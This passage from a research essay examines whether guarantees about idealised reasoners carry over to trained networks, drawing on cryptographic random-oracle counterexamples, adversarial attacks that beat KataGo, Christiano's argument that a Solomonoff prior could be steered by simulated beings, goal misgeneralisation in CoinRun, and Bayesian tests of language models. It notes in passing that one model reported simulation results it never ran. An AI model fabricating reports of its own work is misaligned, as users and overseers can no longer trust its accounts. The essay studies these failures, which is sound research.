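The robot also has two conditions to meet, a correct reward function and a full search for the best route. If the reward function is wrong, a full search is disastrous. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem implies that anyone who claims that getting closer to an ideal is an improvement has to argue for it. The theorem doesn't show that getting closer usually does harm.

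The philosopher Julia Staffel gives such an argument about ideal rationality in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020). Ideally rational people have coherent degrees of confidence, which means their degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. Nobody manages this completely, but Staffel argues that becoming less incoherent can still make people's beliefs more accurate and protect them from sets of bets that guarantee an overall loss, though only if they approach coherence in the right way.

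Suppose someone's confidence is 0.6 that it will rain and 0.8 that it won't. These should add up to 1. We can measure inaccuracy by adding the squared distances from the truth, which gives 0.80 if it rains and 0.40 if it stays dry. The nearest coherent pair is 0.4 and 0.6, which scores 0.72 and 0.32, so moving there reduces inaccuracy whether or not it rains. Going only halfway, to 0.5 and 0.7, also reduces it in both cases. But the pair 0.1 and 0.9 is also coherent, and it scores 1.62 if it rains, about twice the original score. Moving straight toward the nearest coherent pair therefore guarantees an improvement that merely becoming coherent doesn't. Finding the nearest coherent point is easy with two numbers, but with thousands of connected beliefs it may take more computation than a bounded reasoner has.

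It isn't always clear which of two approximations is nearer to the ideal. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, points out that we may have to describe the environment before we can rank them, for example if success in the actual world counts for more than success in remote possibilities. She also discusses a case in which it is unclear which part of the agent should meet the ideal's standard. A diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, then switches to the Xi'an noodles on learning that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, a similar but less tasty dish. An ideal chooser would not let an option it rejects reverse its preference between the other two. In one model, the diner's underlying preferences are consistent, but the diner has only noisy access to them, and the third dish provides a hint. A second model has the same mathematics but identifies the preferences with the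 diner's tendencies to choose, which are inconsistent. Whichever model is right, a guarantee about the underlying preferences would not extend to what the diner orders.

### Proofs that assume a perfectly random function

In cryptography, a guarantee about an ideal can fail for every real substitute. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string, perhaps 256 bits, that looks random. To prove a protocol secure, cryptographers often replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are chosen independently at random. Anyone can ask the oracle for an output, but it has no short description. Engineers then build the protocol with a real hash function and hope it stays secure.

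*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 2008; first presented in 1998) begins with a simple failure. Given a real hash function f, one can design a program that keeps a secret hidden unless the random oracle's output for a message equals f's output. A random 256-bit output matches with a probability of about 10^(−77), so the program is secure with a random oracle. If an engineer then replaces the oracle with f, the outputs always match and the program reveals the secret to everyone.

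Canetti and colleagues proved that designing the protocol first and then drawing the hash function at random from a large family does not solve the problem either. The function must have a short description so that a computer can run it, and an attacker can use that description as an input. That input and its output have a special relationship that nobody could feasibly find with a random oracle. They used this difference to construct encryption and signature schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real family of functions.

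They called these schemes "unnatural" and did not claim to have found a flaw in any published scheme. But they also showed that someone could alter practically any scheme in this way without weakening its proof in the ideal setting. So we can't use the proof to tell the sound schemes from the altered ones.

Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi disagreed about what to conclude and printed their opinions separately. Canetti called the random oracle a bad abstraction for analysing security. Goldreich thought it could help rule out some insecure designs, but that passing this check was no evidence of security. Halevi considered it a very useful engineering tool and much preferred standards based on schemes proved secure in the random oracle model to standards based on schemes without such proofs. He hoped someone would identify the classes of schemes for which security in the model implies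 security in practice.

Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The Random Oracle Model*, took Halevi's position further. They found no evidence that a proof's need for a random oracle indicates a real weakness, and gave examples of protocols whose versions without random oracles had weaknesses the originals lacked. This is a good argument against rejecting a scheme because its proof assumes a random oracle, but it doesn't make the proof a guarantee about the scheme as implemented.

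More recent counterexamples involve systems closer to those in use. In an interactive proof, a checker asks random questions that the prover cannot predict. The Fiat-Shamir method has the prover calculate the questions with a hash function instead, so that people can publish the proof for anyone to check later. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that a dishonest prover could get false statements accepted in a class of proof systems that *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) describes as natural and in practical use. The attack works with any real hash function. Fenzi extended it to systems that prove claims about a program's output, when the attacker controls the program's code.

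The security writer Bruce Schneier was less alarmed. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), he called the circumstances still highly contrived, though he agreed that the result makes general proofs of security for Fiat-Shamir impossible. The two descriptions are compatible, because the proof systems can be ordinary while the programs an attacker feeds them are strange. Such a program can contain the hash function's own code, whereas the original proofs depended on a random oracle having no code to include.

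### Perfect play in the limit and superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Alpha-beta search never worked well for Go, so strong programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the tree through many trial lines of play. A well-known version, UCT, chooses the move at each position with the highest value of

average result + √(2 ln N / n),

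where N is the number of trials that have passed through the position and n is the number that tried this move. The second term favours moves with few trials. Because ln N keeps growing, the program never gives up on a move for good, and with unlimited time it settles on the minimax move.

The theorem allows the search to take a very long time to find the best line. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) studies a game in which a player can stop or continue at each of D steps. With D at 25, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.96, at the second 0.92, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives 1. Because the rewards fall steadily before the end, the search almost never reaches it. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects the original proof and calculates that one variant of UCT needs at least 2^1024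 trials to find the best line. Searching every line would take about 2^25, or 34 million. The paper also proves a similar result for AlphaGo's search method, assuming its network favours neither move.

Few real games are built like this, and tree search often does well long before any guarantee applies. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that UCT consistently beat minimax when neither used knowledge specific to the game. So the theorem about the limit doesn't explain the method's success or show where the method will fail.

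In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour.

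The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

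KataGo learned by playing against itself. An idealised form of self-play is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo remained exploitable even after extensive self-play. Its errors were in positions that it hardly ever reached when playing itself, so they did little harm to its results there. The adversary led it into those positions, much as the optimiser found inputs where the learned reward function was wrong.

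In December 2022 KataGo's developer began to start a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. New adversaries beat both kinds of defended program:

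| Defended program | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91 per cent came from a new attack that didn't involve a ring, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for nothing. The 81 per cent came from an adversary trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was causing the weakness, but the new program also lost to ring attacks.

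Each defended program could beat the attacks it had trained on, and more search usually made it harder to beat. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training against attacks might make them impractical. But the variations that defeated the defended programs look minor to people, and an amateur can learn to handle all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the programs had not learned to recognise rings in general.

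### When the ideal itself may be unsafe

In all these cases the ideal was sound and the approximation failed. But in a 2016 essay on the prior used in Solomonoff induction, Paul Christiano argued that the method might be unsafe even if someone could run it exactly.

Some short programs simulate whole universes. If a universe has simple laws and runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve in it. They might work out that people somewhere else use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and want to influence those decisions. They could pick a part of their own universe that is easy to specify and write a sequence there that imitates those people's data. The hypothesis "run this universe and read that part" would then keep its weight by predicting the data correctly, until the beings chose an important moment to write something false.

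The beings' hypothesis matters only if it is short enough to compete with the true one, and Christiano thought it might be. The true hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe and also where in it the data come from, such as one camera on one planet. The beings can work out for themselves which data are worth imitating, so their hypothesis doesn't need to contain that information. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and theirs takes 990, theirs has 1,024 times the weight. When the two first disagree, the predictor gives the false answer a probability of 99.9 per cent.

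Solomonoff's error bound still holds. The false prediction adds about 6.9 nats of loss, and the bound is 693 nats in total for a true source of 1,000 bits. The hypothesis loses its weight as soon as the true outcome is observed, but by then people may have taken irreversible action based on the prediction.

One objection is that nobody has counted the bits each hypothesis needs. The beings' program has to specify the laws of their universe and the place where they write. The beings must also divide their efforts among many possible targets, which reduces the weight of any one imitation. If their hypothesis were 10 bits longer than the true one, it would have about a thousandth of the true one's weight instead of a thousand times as much.

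It is also doubtful that the beings would have a motive to imitate our data. They would have to simulate our world in detail, and would do so only if they expected to gain something they valued. If people knew about the danger and refused to act on suspicious predictions, the beings would have less reason to try. Christiano's defenders can answer that among so many simulated universes, a few containing beings with the right motives might be enough.

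A more practical objection is that no algorithm people can run will simulate a universe until life evolves. A prior can also penalize computation, as BoMAI's does for memory. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling of running time, a program that needs 10^60 steps is penalized by about 199 bits. The true laws of physics may also take a lot of computation to simulate, so such a prior would penalize the true hypothesis too, perhaps favouring rougher models of the world that need less computation.

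This argument is speculative, and it is not evidence that any existing network contains such beings. But if Christiano is right, an approximation to Solomonoff induction that leaves out these hypotheses would be safer than the ideal, so proving that an algorithm comes closer to the ideal would not show that it was better.

### When a guarantee does carry over

The simplest case is exact equivalence. Alpha-beta pruning returns the same value as the full search to the same depth, so every guarantee about that value carries over.

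Sometimes one property is all that a proof needs. Canetti and colleagues report a construction by Kobbi Nissim that preserves a chosen property of the random oracle. Suppose a protocol is safe as long as nobody can find an input whose output is on a forbidden list, and that for each input at most half of all outputs are forbidden. Draw 200 random strings, and let the function return the first one that isn't forbidden for the input it receives. If inputs are 100 bits long, the chance that any input at all has every string forbidden is at most

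2^100 × 2^(−200) = 2^(−100).

The designer has to know in advance which property the protocol needs. Fenzi's remedy for Fiat-Shamir is similarly specific. If the prover calculates the first question from the statement to be proved rather than from the program that generated it, anyone who could cheat in the published version could also cheat in the underlying proof system.

A uniform error bound, which limits the error in every case, also limits the loss from optimising an approximation. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than η, then the option with the highest learned reward is at most 2η worse than the best option, for the same reason as the 2ε limit in classical learning theory. The same holds for a program that searches to a fixed depth. If its score for every position at that depth is within η of the true value, then so is the minimax value of each move, and the move it picks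 is within 2η of the best. An η of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.02 however many positions the program examines. KataGo had no such bound, since its estimated chance of winning could be above 99 per cent in a game it was about to lose.

Even if the worst error is large, a guarantee may still carry over when optimisation can't find that error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) discusses a case in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the two have the same variance, an option that scores 4 above the average has a true reward about 2 above it. Choosing by score overstates the gain but never turns it into a loss. This depends on the noise having few extreme values. The icy route, by contrast, got the highest score entirely because of a single extreme error.

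Developers can also limit the search itself. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from the best-looking options, such as the top 1 per cent, instead of taking the single best. Choosing from the top 1 per cent caps each option at 100 times its probability under random choice, so the delivery robot would take the icy route at most 1 per cent of the time. Its average reward would be about 0.89, close to the highest possible. The cap works if developers measured the error on the same range of options that the system samples from. A penalty for straying is weaker than a cap, since a large enough learned reward can outweigh it. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward begins to fall, but using it requires knowing how far the learned reward could be from the true one.

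These limits would not have protected KataGo, because its opponent did the searching. A program facing such an opponent needs its error to be small in every situation the opponent can bring about, and none of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested achieved this.

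## Whether trained networks compute what their training objective defines as ideal

KataGo never reached the unexploitable play that an idealised form of self-play guarantees. Networks trained to predict also have an ideal, which under cross-entropy loss is to forecast the true probability of every label or next word. Researchers can measure how close a trained network comes to this ideal only on tasks where they can calculate the best possible forecast, so the most exact evidence comes from small networks and artificial data.

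### Tasks with a known best forecast

Language models can learn a new task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and predicting coin tosses is a simple case. Suppose each training sequence comes from a coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, with equal probability. After one head, Bayes' rule gives the 80 per cent coin a probability of 0.8, so the best forecast of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If every bias were equally likely instead, the best forecast would be 0.67. After ten heads in a row, the best forecasts in the two cases are about 0.80 and 0.92. The network has to learn how the coins were chosen, using only the training sequences.

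Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on each kind of coin and tested both on coins with a bias of 20 or 80 per cent. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the transformer trained on two-bias coins was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. For exact Bayesian forecasters, the difference was 2.290 bits.

They also used a much harder task. Each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently, and the matching of symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian forecaster's loss was 0.0378 bits per symbol higher than that of a forecaster who knew the source. The excess was 0.124 for a Bayesian forecaster that ignored the pairs. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse, at 0.143 and 0.134 in two training runs, but eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.0402 and 0.0397,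 within about 0.002 bits of the exact Bayesian forecaster.

In another test, Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on pairs with a fixed code, then shuffled the code. A Bayesian forecaster based on the old code never recovers from this change. They calculated that it would keep losing about 2.24 bits per symbol, and the transformer was losing 2.31 after 1,024 symbols. The transformer had approximated its ideal closely enough to fail in the same way. Approximating Bayes-optimal prediction for one distribution therefore does not ensure good predictions when the distribution changes.

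Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested a transformer on a hidden rule that pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. Once 17 pairs have been shown, the best forecast gives each of the three remaining outputs a probability of one third. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rules, so a network can't memorise them. The uncertainty in the transformer's forecasts differed from that of the best forecast by an average of 0.003 bits. In another task, a system moved at random among five hidden states and produced symbols that depended on its state. The average difference was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the length used in training and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long.

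These figures depend heavily on the network. Agarwal and colleagues compared the transformer with Mamba and an LSTM, which both read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary, and with a plain layered network. The average errors in bits were:

| Network | Pairing task | Hidden-state task |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Plain layered network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

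For a given task, all four networks were trained with the same loss function and so had the same ideal minimiser, but only some came close to it. The transformer in this comparison had an error on the hidden-state task about 650 times that of the other transformer, which was nearly the same size. The smallest published figures may also need correcting, though they would still be small. Agarwal and colleagues report that the better transformer's forecasts were 0.018 from the exact ones in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence must then be at least 0.00065 nats, but they give 0.00011.

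Other comparisons are similarly mixed. In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026), the error of a network similar to Mamba fell almost to the best possible value, while a simplified transformer's error levelled off above that value however many tasks it trained on. *Universal priors* (2026) tested a transformer on a standard statistical estimation problem and found that the transformer's distance from the exact Bayesian answer was very small compared with the exact answer's own regret.

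### Memorising tasks or learning to solve new ones

In most of these experiments, every training sequence came from a newly drawn task. A real training set contains a limited number of tasks, so a network could approximate either of two different ideals.

Suppose that each task is a line, y = wx plus noise with a variance of 0.25, and that the network must estimate the slope w from examples. Slopes in general follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but the training set contains only two, 1 and −1. The network sees one example, with x = 1 and y = 0.4. A forecaster that knows only the two training slopes gives the slope 1 a probability of 0.96, for an average slope of 0.92. A forecaster that knows the general distribution estimates 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. If the true slope is 0.3, more examples will bring the second forecaster closer to it but make the first more certain that the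 slope is 1.

The memorising forecaster is the ideal minimiser for the training distribution, since no forecaster can beat it on the two slopes that occur there. For new tasks, a user would want the general forecaster. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a version with eight inputs and varied the number of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks' error closely followed that of the memorising forecaster, and they did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they began to depart from it. Training on more examples of each task brought the network closer to the memorising forecaster below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to the general one above it. Above the threshold, the network's error on new tasks also became almost indistinguishable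 from the optimum in their plots.

The networks above the threshold were useful because they had not reached the ideal minimiser for their training distribution. Memorising more than 30,000 slopes would have given a lower training loss. Someone who knew only the loss function and the data would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour on new tasks.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It assumes that training favours functions that have low loss and are simple, and that a function that stores thousands of separate tasks is more complex than one that solves them all by a general method. A formula based on these assumptions, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the trained networks' outputs almost perfectly in three kinds of task. The formula also accounts for networks that first learn the general method and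 later lose it, because with enough training even a small advantage in loss outweighs the extra complexity of storing the tasks. The training time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks.

This raises the possibility that networks above Raventós and colleagues' threshold would also memorise with enough training. The researchers trained some smaller networks four times as long and the threshold did not move, which is evidence that the networks were not simply undertrained, though four times as long may not be enough. Either way, a claim that a network approximates "the" Bayes-optimal prediction is incomplete without the distribution of tasks for which that prediction is optimal.

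### Predicting orbits without using gravity

A network can also be close to its ideal while calculating its predictions in a way that is useless for related tasks. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets from the shapes of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained those shapes with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that predicts orbits works more from their shapes, as Kepler did, or from gravity, as Newton did.

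They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million planetary systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law this is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When they gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, its estimates of the rest were poor.

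Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems. They used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law the estimates followed. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same method found the correct law every time for a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

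This test may be slightly unfair, because the positions contain very little information about the planet's mass, one of the two masses in the formula. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but a heavier planet is also harder to accelerate, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The sun's motion would reveal this mass, but a planet like Jupiter shifts the sun by only about 0.005 of the Earth's distance from the sun, and the network received positions in steps of about 0.014 of that distance. Missing information could explain some of the error in the forces, but it is less likely to explain why none of the five formulas had the force falling with the square of the distance. The network also did badly on 100 other sets of quantities calculated from the masses, positions and velocities, often giving similar answers for systems in very different states.

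None of this contradicts the theory of cross-entropy. The ideal minimiser is a function from past positions to the next position, and a program that fits curves can compute the same function as one that calculates forces. The loss does not depend on forces, so training did not directly favour the program that calculates them.

An experiment with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still had exactly the right set of legal next moves. The networks had kept roughly as much information about the board as they needed to predict a move.

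Other networks have recovered the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which a network learned it from orbital data after researchers built Newton's laws of motion into the network's structure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likewise links what transformers learn about orbits to their inductive biases, meaning which of the functions that fit the data a network and its training method favour. If that is right, a developer who wants a particular mechanism can't rely on the loss to produce it and has to build in a preference for it or check for it afterwards.

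### Inputs that the training distribution leaves out

The ideal minimiser is also silent about situations that never occur in training. The expected loss is an average over inputs,

Σ D(x) × loss(x),

where D(x) is the probability of input x in the training distribution. If D(x) is zero, any output for x gives the same total. There is then no single ideal minimiser, but a whole family of functions that agree on the training distribution and can do anything elsewhere.

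In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a practical version of this problem, which they called underspecification. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies' accuracy typically varied by about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test images, but by more than two points on pixelated ones. A developer could not tell from the usual test which copy would be most accurate on pixelated images.

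Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that the same thing can happen to an agent's goal. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it and went skilfully to the end. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training. Placing the coin randomly in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer, because the two goals then earned different rewards.

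Taylor's imaginary agent that collected gold objects has the same structure. The CoinRun experiments show that ordinary training can produce such an agent. They also show that developers can prevent the problem if they know which two goals to separate. Developers of a general-purpose system may not know which goals those are.

### Consistency in recent language models

Cross-entropy scores a language model's forecasts one at a time, so it does not directly penalise contradictions between the model's answers to related questions. The training text therefore leaves some questions open even when every individual forecast is good.

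A Bayesian's forecast always equals the average of its possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and anyone can check whether a forecaster's answers satisfy it. In the coin example, the forecast after one head was 0.68. Another head would raise it to about 0.765 and a tail would lower it to 0.5, and 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Fabian Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in language models in 2024 and concluded that the models could not in general be Bayesian. But *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models, tested before any further training, updated more consistently than smaller ones.

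In *Latent Coherence* (2026), Potash tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. Suppose a model assigns a 70 per cent chance to a news source being careful, and gives the source's claim a 90 per cent chance of being true if the source is careful and 40 per cent if it is careless. It should then give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the claim with the calculated one.

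GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average differences of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Some others did much worse, especially when a claim combined several parts and the records described the evidence in words. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro remained substantially inconsistent when Potash reworded the question. In every model, the more inconsistent answers also tended to be further from the truth. But consistency did not guarantee accuracy, since GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from the exact ones by an average of 0.34 in log-odds. That is about 8 percentage points for probabilities near one half, several times its average inconsistency.

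Written reasoning can bring a language model much closer to the ideal answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins with hidden attributes. They told language models exactly how the attributes varied within each family and how each test result depended on the attributes. The models had to work out from this how likely each result was for each family, and update their beliefs as results came in. Without written reasoning, all five models strayed far from the exact answer, and ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right family than an exact Bayesian that also chose its own tests. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer. In a version that needed numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and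 almost matched the exact Bayesian.

A model that writes out Bayes' rule and does the arithmetic is useful, but this is weak evidence that its network approximates Bayes-optimal prediction, since a student with a textbook and a calculator could do the same. Inconsistencies in a model's probability judgements also don't prove that its network is far from its training ideal, because people's judgements are often incoherent and a perfect predictor of what people write would reproduce that incoherence. Having coherent beliefs about the world is a different ideal from predicting text accurately, and Bengio and colleagues build this distinction into their predictor's training data.

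### Errors that the training objective predicts

Although the ideal leaves much open, it has helped researchers predict where language models will go wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One test of GPT-4 used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The same steps decode any message, whether or not it makes sense. But GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was improbable.

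Bayes' rule suggests why a network's decoding errors would tend towards common words. Suppose that its imperfect decoding favours the correct word over a similar one by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in that context. Together these give odds of 10 to 1 for the wrong word. If the decoding were exact, how common each word is wouldn't matter, so the ideal minimiser would make no such mistakes on correctly deciphered text. The direction of the errors can therefore be predicted from the training objective, but their number depends on how far the network falls short of the ideal.

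McCoy and colleagues then tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). o1 did much better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable answers to 47 per cent for the least probable. The same pattern appeared in three other tasks, including reversing a list of words. Both models are now old, so these percentages are little guide to what current models can do. The experiments are still good evidence for the method, because McCoy and colleagues derived the effect from the training objective before measuring it.

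Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, went further and derived a lower limit on how often a pretrained model will state falsehoods. Divide all the plausible things a model could write into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Now use the model as a judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Test this judge on a mixture of half training text and half errors picked at random, and let e be the share it gets wrong. Then

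rate of false statements ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of the training text they make up.

The proof adds the probability that the model writes an error the judge accepts to the probability that it writes one the judge rejects. Suppose the judge accepts a share s of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them with probability at least s. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up a share t of the training text. The model must then give rejected statements a total probability of at least t − δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so rejected errors account for at least t − |V|/|E| − δ. The model's total error rate is therefore at least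 s + t − |V|/|E| − δ, where s + t equals 2e.

When the probabilities of all the accepted statements are scaled up or down together, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is exactly δ in size. If δ is large, this scaling alone could lower the loss, so training that gets close to a minimum should make δ small. A model that always answered "I don't know" would state no falsehoods, but it would have a large δ and a high loss, because people rarely write that.

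The limit is easiest to apply to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues assume that each person's birthday is equally likely to be any day and that the training examples are independent draws. Their singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. By an argument that goes back to Alan Turing, this rate is a good estimate of the chance that the next question will be about someone the training data never mentioned. A model has to guess that person's birthday and will nearly always be wrong. If the singleton rate is 20 per cent, a pretrained model will therefore give false birthdays at least about 20 per cent of the time, apart from δ and some terms that are small when there are many examples and many possible answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already shown that errors can arise without any mistakes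 in the training data.

The result concerns Bayes-optimal prediction from limited evidence, so it does not apply to the ideal minimiser, which matches the true distribution, including everyone's birthday, and makes no false statements if that distribution contains none. A learner that has never seen a particular birthday can do no better than spread its probability over the year, and it still writes a date because people do. So a model could state falsehoods because it is a good predictor, and moving it closer to the best possible prediction from its data would not fix this.

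### How close language models come, and to what

Researchers have directly tested whether small networks are Bayes-optimal on artificial tasks, and in the best cases the gap from optimal is a few thousandths of a bit. Nobody can repeat that measurement for ordinary text, because nobody knows the true probability of the next word. If a model's loss is 2 nats per token, almost all of that might come from real unpredictability in the text, or much of it might come from the model's shortcomings.

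Researchers can only estimate by extrapolation how much of a large language model's loss is above the lowest achievable loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a curve to the losses of more than 400 language models and projected that a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data would still have a loss of 1.69 nats per token. By their formula, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would be about 0.25 nats above that floor. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the curve to part of the same data in 2024 and got a floor of 1.82 nats, with the same model about 0.16 nats above it. The two estimates of the floor differ by far more than the errors in the small experiments. The claim that a network approximates Bayes-optimal prediction is therefore well tested for some small transformers, but reasonable and untested for a large language model.

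Even if the claim were true of a pretrained model, few people use such a model directly. Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a check. A common objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × divergence from the pretrained model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty for straying. The ideal for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

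pretrained probability × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3, that only B earns a reward of 1, and that β is 0.5. The new ideal gives B a probability of 0.76. Without the penalty, it would give B a probability of 1.

The formula looks like Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) puts this kind of training and in-context learning into one Bayesian framework. But a reward is evidence of truth only if the people or programs that give it reward true answers. The probability of 0.76 in the example reflects how strongly the developers rewarded B and how heavily they penalised change, and isn't a forecast of anything.

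OpenAI saw this kind of effect in GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the pretrained model's confidence on a set of multiple-choice questions differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.007. After further training, including reinforcement learning, the average difference was 0.074.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models create a similar problem by rewarding guesses, which leads to false statements. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The ideal under that rule is always to guess, since even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers and telling the model how many. With a penalty of 3 points, an answer that is 75 per cent likely to be right has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 =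 0, the same as "I don't know", so the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident.

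## What to require before a system is trusted

People need more evidence before they rely on a system when its mistakes would do more harm, just as a model should be more confident before it answers when a wrong answer would do more harm. The third disagreement among the four views is about how much evidence is enough. Reliabilists would get most of it from testing, but simple arithmetic limits what testing can show.

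### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure, and that each test had the same probability p of ending in failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when

p ≈ 3/n,

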